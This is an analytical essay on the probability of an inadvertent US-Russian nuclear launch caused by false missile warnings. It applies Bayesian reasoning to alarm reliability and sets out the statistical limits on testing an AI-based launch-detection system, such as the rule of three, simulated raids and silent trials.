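- **Crises.** The yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis lies between 0 and 6%, with 2% most likely, which corresponds to one Cuban Missile Crisis in 50 years. A crisis lasts 13 to 30 days.
- **Launch decisions.** In a crisis, the chance that a leader launches on a false warning that reaches a missile attack conference could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. In calm periods the range is the same but lower values are more likely.

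| Yearly probability of an inadvertent launch | Calm periods and crises | Crises only |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90% interval | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

The right-hand column assumes that no leader would believe a false alarm in a calm period. The figures appear in both the preprint and the journal version by Barrett and colleagues. The terrorist branch adds little, producing 0.0006 missile attack conferences a year in the median estimate, compared with 0.01 from ordinary false alarms.

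The intervals are wide. The upper end of the main estimate is 350 times the lower end, and the mean is about twice the median because a minority of very dangerous combinations pulls it up. In *New Paper*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's blog post on the work, a co-author worried that quoting the yearly probability would give readers a false sense of precision. Barrett and colleagues likewise put less weight on specific values than on ranges and trends.

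On the average inputs, the two countries are in a crisis only about 0.16% of the time, or some 14 hours a year, yet that time contributes about half of the mean risk. In this model, a day in a crisis is therefore hundreds of times more dangerous than an ordinary day. The inputs also imply roughly one inadvertent launch for every two to five crises, allowing for rounding. That rate seems high, but it can hardly be checked against history because the only full crisis in the record, over Cuba in 1962, came before the modelled warning systems existed.

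### More distance and lower alert

Barrett and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the risk without changing the detectors. The first, from Mosher and colleagues, is to keep missile submarines far enough from the other country's coast that their missiles would take as long to arrive as intercontinental ones. The second, from Podvig, is to lower the alert level of nuclear forces part of the time, without the other side knowing when.

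| Median yearly probability | Calm periods and crises | Crises only |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One country moves its submarines back | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Both move their submarines back | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| One country lowers its alert half the time | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| Both lower their alert half the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Moving submarines back cuts the median risk by two-thirds, or by nine-tenths if only crises are counted. This is good evidence that decision time matters a great deal in the model, but the median makes the change look more effective than the mean does, and the mean is the better figure for expected harm. As Barrett and colleagues describe the fault tree, decision time affects only the display conferences that stay unresolved in a crisis. Crises account for about half of the mean risk, so longer decision times could cut the mean by about half at most.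 More time would probably help in calm periods too, but the model leaves that out.

The result for lowered alert is less informative because Barrett and colleagues assume that a country at lowered alert would not launch on a false alarm. Under that assumption, if both countries spend half the time at lowered alert, the risk must fall by about half. The calculation estimates how much lowered alert would reduce the risk if it works, but does not test whether it would work.

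### Why fewer alarms barely reduce the estimate

Barrett and colleagues also tried reducing the number of false alarms and found that the risk did not fall in proportion. The cause is mostly statistical, so the finding is weaker support for the third view than it first appears, and less discouraging for anyone who hopes that AI will help by removing alarms.

No American threat assessment conference is known to have led to a missile attack conference, but that doesn't mean the chance is zero. One estimate starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the record. After n threat assessment conferences, none of which led to a missile attack conference, the probability p has the density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, whose mean is 1/(n + 2). The mean is one half before any conferences and one in 76 after 74 of them.

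A simplified version of the calculation shows what happens when alarms become rarer. Suppose the system has operated for 37 years, the period Barrett and colleagues assume.

| Threat assessment conferences a year | Past conferences | Estimated chance that one goes further | Expected missile attack conferences a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74 | 1 in 76 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 37 | 1 in 39 | 0.026 |
| 0.4 | About 15 | About 1 in 17 | 0.024 |

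An 80% cut in alarms lowers the estimate by only about 10%. Fewer alarms mean fewer chances for something to go wrong, but also fewer past successes and so more doubt about the next alarm, and these two effects nearly cancel. Barrett and colleagues describe the result of their full model only as "not entirely proportional", which suggests that the effects offset each other less there than in this version.

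The calculation estimates the risk as if the old system had always produced fewer alarms. But a government that installs a better detector tomorrow would still have its record of 74 alarms handled safely. If the remaining alarms were of the same kind as before, it could keep the estimate of one in 76, and 0.4 conferences a year would lead to an expected 0.005 missile attack conferences a year, which is the full 80% reduction.

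The same method also has the odd consequence that discounting a near miss can raise the estimated danger. For calm periods, Barrett and colleagues used only one case to estimate the chance that a leader launches. In that case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, Russian leaders supposedly considered a launch and decided against it, so the formula gives an average of one in three. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used his nuclear suitcase to confer about the rocket at all. If he is right and the case does not count, the average rises to one half.

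The artefact still reflects a real effect. The record of safe outcomes comes from a particular set of sensors, displays and officers, and a new system may fail in ways those officers have never seen. If an AI filter removes the easy alarms and leaves the hard ones, officers may not recognise false alarms as reliably as before. With no relevant record, the formula would put the chance that an alarm goes further at one half, which is far too pessimistic for officers who can still see the sensor data. The right estimate lies between one half and one in 76, depending on how much the new alarms resemble the old ones. The model therefore supports caution about a new system's alarms, but it gives no good reason to think that removing alarms is useless.

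### What the estimates rest on

The years without an inadvertent launch are also weak evidence about the yearly risk. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 such years can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly probability above about 8%. If the true figure were 2%, there would still be a 47% chance of going 37 years without a launch. They also compared their median estimate with Martin Hellman's estimate of about 1% for the yearly risk of nuclear war between the two countries from all causes. The figures are close, but Hellman's includes deliberate war, and Barrett and colleagues borrowed his estimate of how often crises occur, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

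Their alarm data were three decades old at publication and are now more than four decades old. They treat Soviet and Russian systems as equivalent to American ones, although no comparable count of Russian alarms exists. They also assume that false alarms are independent of one another and no more frequent in a crisis. In a crisis, both sides might test missiles, move forces and interfere with sensors, which could produce several confusing signals at once.

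Perhaps the weakest input is the leader's decision. Letting the chance of a launch be anything from 0 to 1 honestly expresses ignorance, but the average is one half, so a leader who receives a false warning of attack in a crisis is in effect assumed to be as likely as not to launch. If the true chance were one in 20, the crisis part of the risk would be ten times smaller. Barrett and colleagues concede that the shortcomings of their approach may be most obvious here, since no such launch has occurred.

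They think they probably overestimated the chances of a crisis and of a terrorist attack, but they also left out many possible failures, so the total could be too low. Scouras (2019) seems right to conclude more broadly, in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, that the likelihood of nuclear war is highly uncertain. He also carefully separates likelihood from consequences.

The comparisons are more reliable than the estimates of total risk. If the chance of a launch decision were ten times lower, moving submarines back would still remove about the same share of the crisis risk. The claim that decision time matters follows from the structure of the problem, so it does not depend on a precise figure for the yearly risk.

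### Whether deterrence needs a prompt launch

The main objection to relaxing launch policy is that it might invite an attack. If a country's missiles and command posts could not survive a first strike, a country that kept a promise to wait would lose them. Barrett reports that some Russian analysts want to be able to launch on warning because Russia's forces might not survive long enough to respond after an attack. Similar arguments led both superpowers to develop the option during the Cold War.

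According to Common Dreams (2015), a group of US and Russian generals argued that giving up launch on warning would not destabilise deterrence, since both countries have forces designed to survive a first strike and retaliate. They called the policy a Cold War relic "whose risk today far exceeds its value". The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), likewise saw no appreciable security benefit in keeping hundreds of weapons ready for rapid launch.

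The generals' argument is convincing for a country whose submarines can hide and whose leaders can still reach them after an attack. It is weaker for one that keeps most of its warheads in fixed silos or fears losing its command posts. How much extra risk of a missed attack such a country should accept depends on how bad it considers each kind of error.

The objection also applies unevenly to the two proposals in the 2013 model. A country gives up prompt launch while its alert level is lowered. Podvig answers that an attacker who can't tell when the level is lowered must assume the forces are ready. This works only while the alert level stays secret, and Barrett and colleagues warn that one side might be the first to learn to detect the other's level, which would make a first strike more tempting. They suggest continually testing the secrecy with teams that play the adversary.

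Moving submarines back leaves both countries free to launch before impact and gives them longer to decide, so the deterrence objection is much weaker against it. The difficulty is that the countries would have to trust each other. Each navy would have to show that its submarines were far away without revealing exactly where they were, and a country could exploit the agreement by bringing one close for a surprise attack. Barrett and colleagues did not model deliberate war, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute says that researchers should study how the measures would affect it before recommending either one.

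## What an alarm proves when attacks are almost unknown

Error rates describe how a warning system performs over years, but an officer has to judge one alarm at a time. The officer needs the posterior probability, which is the chance that an attack is real given that the system has reported one. This depends on how often the detector is wrong and how often real attacks happen (the base rate).

People easily forget the base rate. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (Hair, 2012) gives an example from the search for alien radio signals. A telescope records a million unusual signals, ten of them artificial, and the software that sorts them misclassifies one in 1,000 signals of either kind. It flags all ten artificial signals and about 1,000 natural ones, so only about 1% of the flagged signals are artificial. Someone who hears that the software is 99.9% accurate might expect 99.9%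 of them to be. For 92% of the flagged signals to be artificial, the software could misclassify only about one signal in a million.

### Bayes' rule in rates

Hair could count his signals, but in missile warning it is unclear what counts as one harmless event. Rates per year avoid the problem. If a is the rate of real attacks, d the share of them that the system reports in time, and f the rate of false alarms, Bayes' rule gives

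posterior probability = ad / (ad + f)

The alarms must all come from the same stage of the warning process. Hart and Goldwater recorded four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, or about 2.7 serious false alarms a year. If real attacks occur at a rate of 1 in 1,000 a year and the system reports all of them, about 1 alarm in 2,700 is real. For a month of severe crisis, the assumed chance of an attack is 1%. Both attack rates are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

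| Situation | False alarms expected | Assumed chance of attack | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm year, present system | 2.7 | 0.1% | 1 in 2,700 |
| Calm year, tenfold fewer false alarms | 0.27 | 0.1% | 1 in 270 |
| Crisis month, present system | 0.225 | 1% | 4% |
| Crisis month, tenfold fewer false alarms | 0.0225 | 1% | 31% |

The figure of 2.7 a year is rough, because a true rate anywhere from about 0.7 to 7 a year could plausibly have produced four conferences in 18 months. One of the four followed a real Soviet training launch, and officers called another mainly to close an incident they already thought was false. Leaving out those two would halve the rate, but even then only about one in 1,300 alarms in a calm year would be real.

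A better detector therefore makes each remaining alarm more believable, which makes the alarm more useful but also changes what officers can safely assume. With the present system in a calm year, an officer who dismissed every alarm would be right 2,699 times in 2,700. With the better detector in a crisis month, that officer would dismiss a real attack nearly one time in three, while an officer who believed every alarm would be wrong more than two times in three.

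The prior probability of an attack also affects how much a cut in false alarms reduces the danger. If leaders' likelihood of acting on an alarm rose in exact proportion to the posterior probability that the attack was real, then in the crisis month false alarms would become ten times rarer, but leaders would be about seven times more likely to act on each one. The danger from false alarms would therefore fall by only about 28%. In the calm year it would hardly fall at all. Real leaders don't follow such an exact rule, and how sure they should be before acting depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

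### What a second sensor adds

An officer rarely has to decide on one report alone. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) explains, for radar, that the posterior probability after one measurement becomes the starting point for the next. This is easiest to calculate in odds. The odds of an attack after the second report equal the odds after the first, multiplied by how many times more likely the second report is in a real attack than in a false alarm.

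Suppose a second sensor, such as a radar, detects 95% of real attacks and falsely reports an attack in 1 of every 1,000 intervals without one. A report from it is then 950 times as likely during a real attack as at other times. In a calm year with the present system, a report from the second sensor raises the odds of a real attack from 1:2,700 to about 1:3, a probability of 26%. If the second sensor is working and reports nothing, that is strong evidence against an attack, and the probability falls to about 1 in 54,000.

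All this assumes that the sensors err independently. Suppose two sensors each err once in 1,000 hourly intervals, or about nine times a year. If their errors are unrelated, they err together once in a million intervals, or about once in 114 years. If a tenth of the first sensor's errors share a cause with the second's, they err together about once in 10,000 intervals, or once in 14 months.

The one-tenth figure is invented, but it shows how even a small overlap in errors can greatly reduce the benefit of a second sensor. When the first sensor is wrong, the second now has a one in ten chance of being wrong too, so its agreement multiplies the odds of a real attack by only about 9.5.

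| Situation | First alarm alone | Second sensor agrees, errors independent | Second sensor agrees, a tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm year, present system | 1 in 2,700 | 26% | 1 in 285 |
| Calm year, tenfold fewer false alarms | 1 in 270 | 78% | 3% |
| Crisis month, present system | 4% | 98% | 30% |
| Crisis month, tenfold fewer false alarms | 31% | 99.8% | 81% |

The last column favors the better detector because its figures are based on the assumption that shared errors become rarer along with the rest. A classifier might instead remove the easy errors, such as glare that would never have triggered a radar, and leave the shared ones. If it removed every error except the tenth that both sensors share, all the remaining false alarms would appear on both. The second sensor's agreement would then add no evidence, and still only about one in 285 double alarms in a calm year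 would be real.

Astronomers have the same problem with supernovae. *SNEWS* describes a network of detectors that should send astronomers no more than one false alarm a century, although each detector may raise one a week. The network requires detectors to raise alarms within ten seconds of each other, which two unrelated detectors would do by chance only once in several centuries. This calculation assumes the alarms are uncorrelated, so the team was also investigating whether some might have a common cause. Its detectors produce enough false alarms for such a study, but a warning system with three serious false alarms a year would need decades to reveal a modest correlation.

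Two sensors of the same type are partly independent. Arms Control Wonk (2008) argues that watching a missile with two satellites makes it possible to track it in three dimensions, but that eliminating false alarms may be an even better reason to do it. Reflected sunlight that dazzles one satellite may miss another at a different angle. But both would see a large fire, and similar software would process their data.

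A model that combines infrared and radar data can introduce overlap between warnings even when the sensors have none. Officers might then count the same evidence twice, by treating a fused assessment as confirmation of the satellite report that went into it. Richter and Tom also point out that cruise missiles and bombers are hard to check with two types of sensor because they give off much less heat than a ballistic missile.

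### Where the base rate comes from

Analysts can take the detector's false alarm rate from records, but they have to estimate the attack rate by judgment. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck (1995), in *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, warned that such probabilities may be "fuzzy" because so little evidence supports them.

Several people have tried to estimate the yearly probability of nuclear war. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, reviewed the earlier attempts and found only a handful. Scouras (2021), in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, collected expert opinions as well as calculations. Two of the more developed estimates come from Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, and Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*

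| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly figure | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple count, discussed by Baum and colleagues | Nuclear war | 1.4% | One war in 72 years |
| Hellman's 2008 estimate | Nuclear use in a crisis like that over Cuba | 0.2% to 1% | Frequency of past crises multiplied by assumed chances of escalation |
| Hellman's later estimate | Major nuclear war | About 1% | Middle of a range from 0.1% to 10% |
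| Lundgren, narrower estimate | Cold War crises and mishaps | 1.3% | Bayesian updating on near misses |
| Lundgren, broader estimate | The same, plus conventional war that turns nuclear | 2.1% | The same, allowing for more or fewer incidents than occurred |
| Lugar survey, reported by Scouras | Any attack with a nuclear explosion, including terrorism | About 3.4% | Average of 79 experts' answers for a ten-year period |

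Most of these figures are near 1%, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who starts with no opinion and learns that 66 years have passed without a nuclear war will arrive at about 1%. Treating every yearly probability as equally likely at the start gives 1.5%, and the starting assumption that Lundgren prefers when nothing is known gives 0.7%. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000 per year, there would almost certainly still have been no nuclear war in those 66 years, and the estimates would be the same.

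Hellman's later figure depends on its upper and lower limits. He thinks 10% a year is too high because the world has survived 66 years of nuclear deterrence. This is a good argument, since the chance of surviving that long at that rate would be about 1 in 1,000. He thinks 0.1% a year is too low because it would mean surviving for about a thousand years, through roughly fifteen crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis, and at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war.

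That second argument depends on how dangerous such a crisis is. President Kennedy put the odds of war over Cuba at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the chance of nuclear war at up to 1 in 100. Fifteen crises would almost certainly lead to war if Kennedy was right, but the chance is only about 14% if Bundy was, and then Hellman's lower limit does not hold.

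Lundgren's method is more elaborate. He assigned units of risk to known mishaps, counting false missile warnings as five times as likely to mislead as ordinary mishaps in a crisis, for a total of 100 units. He then counted one mistake, the Soviet alarm of 1983, which he treats as a genuine error by the Soviet command even though Petrov reported it as false. His estimate of the chance that a mishap would cause nuclear war during the Cold War is 35% with that incident and 15% without it, so it depends heavily on how Petrov's actions are interpreted.

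He also tested the narrower estimate by halving or doubling all seven of its main inputs. The chance of nuclear war over 44 years then ranged from 7% to 91%, or roughly 0.2% to 5% a year. He warns readers against picking whatever figure they like from this range, and he is right that the extremes are less likely than the middle. But he chose many of the inputs himself, such as an 80% chance of war if officers had believed the test data of November 1979, and no record exists to check them against.

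Expert surveys don't help much. Answers to the Lugar survey, which a US senator's office published in 2005, ranged from 0 to 100%. Scouras notes that individual judgments tend to be 1% or 50%, which suggests that intuition about nuclear war is very coarse.

### Which cases to count

A base rate depends on which cases are treated as comparable. Counting one nuclear war in 72 years means treating 1945 as comparable with the present, but Baum and colleagues point out that only one country had nuclear weapons then and it had no nuclear retaliation to fear. If the comparison includes only wars in which more than one side had nuclear weapons, the number of nuclear wars falls to zero.

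Near misses add information only if people can agree how near they were. Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents, including the Second World War, and describe 14 ways nuclear war could begin. They decline to calculate a probability because it would require too much guesswork. They also note that a very large nuclear war might have left no one to record it. Survivors will always find a historical record without such a war, so the record may make the risk look too low.

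The posterior probability depends on the rate of real missile attacks on the country that is watching, which the table doesn't give. Neither a nuclear war between India and Pakistan nor one that the United States began by mistake would count for the United States. A mistaken Russian launch would count, because the missiles would be real. Since mishaps make up most of Lundgren's narrower estimate, the rate of attack on any one country could be well below the rate of nuclear war.

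That makes 1 in 1,000 reasonable only as an example. If the true rate were 1 in 100, about 1 in 270 alarms from the present system would be real, the same proportion that a tenfold cut in false alarms would give at 1 in 1,000. Uncertainty about the attack rate can therefore matter as much as a large improvement in the detector. Averaging the possible rates doesn't remove this uncertainty. If 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 seem equally likely, their average is about 1 in 200, which comes almost entirely from the more pessimistic figure.

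### Why calm and crisis need separate rates

An average over many years hides short periods of much higher risk. Hellman thinks that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably contained more than 10% of all the risk of the past 66 years, although it made up only 0.13% of the time. On those figures, that month was nearly 90 times as dangerous as the average of the other months. He still uses a constant rate to estimate future risk, because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

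That is sensible for planning but wrong for judging an alarm, since officers know whether they are in a crisis. In the worked example, a system that kept using the calm-period attack rate of 1 in 1,000 a year during the crisis month would put the chance that an alarm was real at 1 in 2,700. Under the example's assumptions, the correct figure is 4%, more than 100 times higher.

Even when a crisis is known to be under way, two well-informed people could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same alarm, because they may disagree about how likely an attack was beforehand. If we treat Bundy's 1% and Kennedy's one in three as the chance of a missile attack during the crisis month, an alarm from the present system would have a 4% chance of being real on Bundy's figure and a 60% chance on Kennedy's. With a tenth as many false alarms, the chances would be 31% and 94%. This is a simplification,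 because Kennedy was talking about war in general.

The false alarm rate also changes in a crisis. Baum and colleagues expect some kinds of false threat to become more common and more convincing when tension is high. If false alarms tripled during the crisis month, the posterior probability would fall from 4% to 1.5% with the present system, and from 31% to 13% with the better detector. A system that raised its estimate of the attack rate in a crisis but not its estimate of the false alarm rate would overstate the danger.

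### Political context as a prior

A general model could use news, intelligence reports and military movements to estimate the attack rate, known in Bayesian terms as the prior. The alternative is to give the model only sensor data and have people judge the context.

The Soviet alarm of 1983 is the best argument for including context. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the automated system reported a missile strike with the "highest" confidence, yet Petrov put the odds that it was real at 50/50. He reasoned in part that the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles. A program could use the same reasoning. Suppose one real attack in 50 would open with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. A report of five missiles would then be 25 times more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack, and would lower a 31% posterior probability of attack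 to less than 2%.

Petrov's odds also show how hard it is to judge this by instinct. An alarm has an even chance of being real only when attacks are as frequent as false alarms. At the example's false alarm rate, that would require a 22.5% chance of attack that month. Petrov may well have overestimated the odds and still made the right decision.

However, Petrov was assuming that the enemy would not open a war with only five missiles. Lundgren points out that five missiles could have carried fifty warheads and that Petrov could not know whether more would follow. If a government built this assumption into its software and an enemy found out, the enemy could open with a small strike on command posts and expect the system to discount it.

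Political tension is harder to use as context because it has no fixed connection with what an attack looks like on a screen. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) proposes a model for intelligence warning that updates the probability of an attack as reports arrive and helps an analyst decide when to alert a superior. It uses the days before Pearl Harbor as its example. The example shows how context could stop officers from dismissing a real attack, but the relevant reports are much easier to pick out now that the outcome is known.

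Suspicion can also be self-confirming. One country raises its alert level because it fears an attack, and its rival does the same in response. If a model treats the rival's alert as new evidence of hostile plans, it raises the prior because of something its own side caused. If this raises the assumed chance of attack in the crisis month from 1% to 10%, the probability that an alarm from the better detector is real rises from 31% to 82%, even though the sensor data are the same.

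In November 1983, NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Lundgren says Soviet leaders seem to have suspected that it was cover for a first strike, and he assumes they needed less evidence to believe in an attack while they feared one. Software could also report an attack on less evidence if developers trained it on assessments by people who were afraid.

Facts about the alarm itself, such as the number of missiles and where they seem to be heading, can go into a model if officers know which assumptions it makes about an enemy's plans, but the political prior is safer outside it. The system could report how much more likely the sensor data are in an attack than in a false alarm, then show the posterior probability for several attack rates. In the crisis month, officers would see a posterior of 31% for an assumed 1% chance of attack and 82% for an assumed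 10% chance. They would still have only minutes to decide which assumption to believe, but they could see that the sensor evidence was the same in both cases.

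## What tests can show about an AI warning system

To use Bayes' rule to calculate the chance that an alarm is real, someone must first measure the detector's error rates. Nobody has tested a warning system on a real nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. Serious false alarms are also rare. Hart and Goldwater recorded about 2.7 threat assessment conferences a year. At that rate, a three-month trial would have about an even chance of including none, even if the new system were no better than the old one.

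### The rule of three

A clean record does not show that a system never fails, but it does limit how often the system is likely to fail. Suppose the system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would get through n trials with no failures less than 5% of the time. The same rule works for alarms that arrive over time. At a rate of r a year, the chance of no alarms in T years is e^(−rT), so the limit is about 3/T a year.

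A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, which makes the required record more than half as long again.

| Claim to show with 95% confidence | Record needed with no failures | Record needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2.7 serious false alarms a year | 1.1 years | 1.8 years |
| Fewer than 0.27 a year, a tenfold improvement | 11 years | 18 years |
| Fewer than one a century | 300 years | 470 years |
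| Fewer than 1% of launches missed | 300 launches | 470 launches |
| Fewer than 0.1% of launches missed | 3,000 launches | 4,700 launches |

The first row makes the task look easier than it is, because the figure of 2.7 comes from only four conferences. A test that allows for chance in both the old and new counts needs about 20 months without a serious false alarm. The old count also reflects the equipment of 1980. If today's system has one serious false alarm every ten years, a new system would need to run for 30 years without one to show that it was better.

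A good system can also fail such a test by bad luck. Even if the new system's true rate were only 0.27 serious false alarms a year, it would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one during the 1.1-year trial.

Running 300 copies of the system to monitor the same sky for a year provides little more evidence than running one, because they all detect the same glare and the same falling rocket bodies.

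### How many launches there are to test on

Missed launches are easier to study because there are now many more launches. In 1980, Brown cited 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year. At that rate, 300 launches would have taken five or six years. Countries attempted 329 launches to orbit in 2025, the most in any year, and 226 in 2026 up to late September, according to *Satellite statistics* on Jonathan's Space Pages, a website run by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell. At the 2025 rate, 300 space launches take about eleven months.

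No worldwide count of missile tests seems to be public. North Korea alone conducted more than 272 missile launches between 2012 and 2025, or about 19 a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *North Korean Missile Test Activity* (2023, updated 2026).

Wars add far more launches. The US military tracked more than 11,000 missile launches after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, according to Aviation Week's *Spacecom*. *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (Grim, 2025) describes thousands of launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years. A detector that caught all 11,000 launches would have a miss rate below about 0.03%.

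That limit would apply only to launches like the ones in the sample. Most missiles fired in Ukraine have a much shorter range than the ones a nuclear attack on North America would use. Space rockets are closer in size to intercontinental missiles, but they fly to orbit, usually from known sites. The United States made 181 of the 329 orbital launch attempts in 2025.

Repeated launches of one type of rocket are not independent trials, because a model that recognises the rocket once will probably recognise it every time. If 300 launches involve only 30 types of rocket, a perfect score shows only that the model would miss fewer than about 10% of types. The same score on 300 independent launches would show that it would miss fewer than about 1% of launches.

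Testers can count a launch as missed only if they know it happened. They can check a space launch against public records, but if every sensor misses a small missile fired at night in a war, they may never learn of it. The measured miss rate is therefore likely to be too low.

### Recorded launches

The simplest test is to run the new software on stored sensor data from real launches and false tracks. Northrop's study did this with more than 100,000 tracks, and its software reportedly discarded no real event.

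The strength of this result depends on how many of the tracks were real, and the public accounts do not give that number. The Space Force counts about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. If the study had the same mix, it contained only about 83 real events, and a perfect score on them would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 3.6%. Northrop may well have included a larger share of real launches, as developers often do with rare cases.

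Recorded launches also can't include a missile that nobody has fired yet. Testers can simulate a new missile by removing every launch of one missile type from the training data and checking whether the model recognises that type. If they instead split the launches at random between training and testing, the model will have seen near-copies of most of the test cases.

Astronomers who search for alien technology have a more severe version of the same problem, since they have no confirmed signal to test on. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) describes how researchers froze a trained neural network and gave it 15,000 artificial signals. The network missed signals whose shape it did not recognise. It also detected a smaller share of signals as they became brighter, even for the kind it had been trained on. A test using only faint signals would not have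 revealed this unexpected decline.

Missile testers could do the same by adding artificial plumes of many shapes and strengths to real satellite recordings. The alien-signal test also showed why false alarms and missed detections need to be measured together. A filter the researchers had specified in advance removed the false alarms only by removing the detections too.

### Why one launch is a poor stand-in for a mass attack

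Hundreds of missiles launched within minutes would produce heat sources close together and a sudden surge in data. An attacker might also blind sensors or cut communications at the same time. A system with an excellent record on single launches can therefore still fail during a mass attack.

A warning system can detect launches but report them late, and a count of detected launches would miss that delay entirely. Iran's missile and drone attack on Israel in April 2024 gave some evidence of this. American crews had by then watched two years of missile launches in Ukraine. Yet Schiess of the Space Force said that, although the system had provided the warning needed, "it wasn't good enough. There was latency in it" (US Space Force, *Space Force, Air Force leaders discuss Missile Defense Strategy*).

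In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome*, Schiess says crews had resolved some of the delays by Iran's next attack in October 2024 and were much faster. Combs (2026), in *No one can hear you screen*, reports similar praise for the system from the head of US Space Command. Both accounts come from the system's operators and give no figures for misses or delays. The attacks were also on Israel and the Middle East rather than North America.

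If each of 100 missiles in a mass attack had an independent 1% chance of escaping detection, the chance of all of them escaping would be practically zero. But if a software overload disabled the system in 1% of mass attacks, it would miss those attacks however well it detected single missiles. Tests on single launches provide almost no evidence about such an overload. A raid of 100 missiles counts as only one trial, so showing that the system fails in fewer than 1% of raids would take 300 raids.

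### Simulated attacks

Only simulation can supply that many raids. *Improved protection against missile attacks* (2025), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes how simulation is used for launch detection. A program called MATISSE generates images of an imagined attack, from launch until the last booster stage burns out. It models the missile's heat along its path, the observer's position and the effect of the atmosphere. Engineers then use these images to adjust their detection algorithms.

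Training a detector on simulated missiles is a sensible way to develop it. But if the same simulator also generates the test data, a high score shows only that the detector has learned how that simulator represents missiles. A separate team with its own simulator would make the test harder, although both teams might rely on the same mistaken intelligence about an enemy's weapons.

Simulation is most useful for finding failures. If the system slows down or merges tracks when 300 missiles appear at once, engineers have found a definite fault. If it passes 10,000 simulated raids without a failure, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 0.03% with 95% confidence, but only for raids produced by that simulator.

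### Replaying past false alarms

Testers could also run the new system on known false alarms, but there are too few to give a meaningful error rate. Even a perfect score on the seven main incidents would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 35%, at 95% confidence. Developers would also know the cases in advance and could design the system to pass.

Replaying only the sensor data from the June 1980 false alarm would not test a classifier. The sensors never registered an attack, so the classifier would correctly report no missiles and appear to have solved the problem. To reproduce the alarm, testers would have to put the false missile counts into the messages that left NORAD's computer. They could then vary the fault by changing different digits, corrupting a different line or loading exercise data into one display but not another.

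Passing a replay of known false alarms is a good minimum requirement. A system that accepts one as real should not enter service, but passing is little evidence of how the system will handle the next fault, which will probably be new.

### Running the new system silently

The most realistic test is to connect the new system to the live sensor data and record its conclusions without showing them to the officers on duty. Evaluators later compare those conclusions with the existing system's reports and with what turned out to be true. Both systems face the same weather, launches and equipment faults, so neither gets an easier set of cases.

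Such a trial would reveal some effects much sooner than others. The Space Force tracks about 217 potential missile events a day, so an 80% cut in false tracks would be obvious within days. Display conferences on possible threats occurred about eight times a month in 1979 and 1980, and at that rate a large reduction would show within a few months. A reduction in threat assessment conferences would take years to show. Fewer false tracks may not mean fewer serious alarms, though evaluators will be tempted to use the early results to predict the later ones.

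The testers would also have to guess what the officers would have done. A silent alarm doesn't lead to a conference, so nobody finds out whether a duty officer would have dismissed it in ten seconds or called a general. The test therefore measures only the machine, and only in peacetime unless a crisis happens to occur during the trial.

Gravitational-wave astronomy has a roughly comparable public test. *GWSkyNet-Multi II* (2025) compares a machine-learning classifier with the official alerts for 180 possible signals from May 2023 to December 2024. The first official classifications matched the later, human-checked ones in 165 cases (92%), and the classifier was about as accurate.

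But 159 of the 180 signals came from merging black holes, so a program that gave that answer every time would have scored 88%. Only 18 were glitches, the equivalent of false alarms, so the overall accuracy could hide poor performance on them. The same problem is extreme in missile warning, where a machine that never reported a nuclear attack would have been right every day since 1966.

A silent system has to receive live data, so it can't run in a separate test centre. According to the GAO, such a centre was NORAD's remedy after the false alarm of November 1979. The connection should carry data only into the silent system, so that its output can't reach an operational display.

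Trials with the real satellites have a precedent. Before accepting an earlier upgrade to the SBIRS ground system, the Air Force had the upgraded system command all the missile-warning satellites at once, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That trial checked that the upgrade worked, which is easier than showing that it makes fewer errors.

### What happens to the record after retraining

Each time Northrop retrains its software to include a new weapon, the model changes, and it may behave differently even on missiles that it used to classify correctly. Its earlier record is still relevant because most of the data and the design stay the same, but that record no longer exactly describes the system in service.

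Suppose developers retrain a model every year. A year without a serious false alarm can show only that the current version's rate is below three a year, which is not enough to show an improvement on the old figure of 2.7. Evaluators might also count half of the previous version's record, a quarter of the one before that, and so on. The total would never exceed two years of evidence, so even a record with no serious false alarms could not show a rate below 1.5 a year. The choice of one half is arbitrary, but any fixed discount would limit the total in a similar way.

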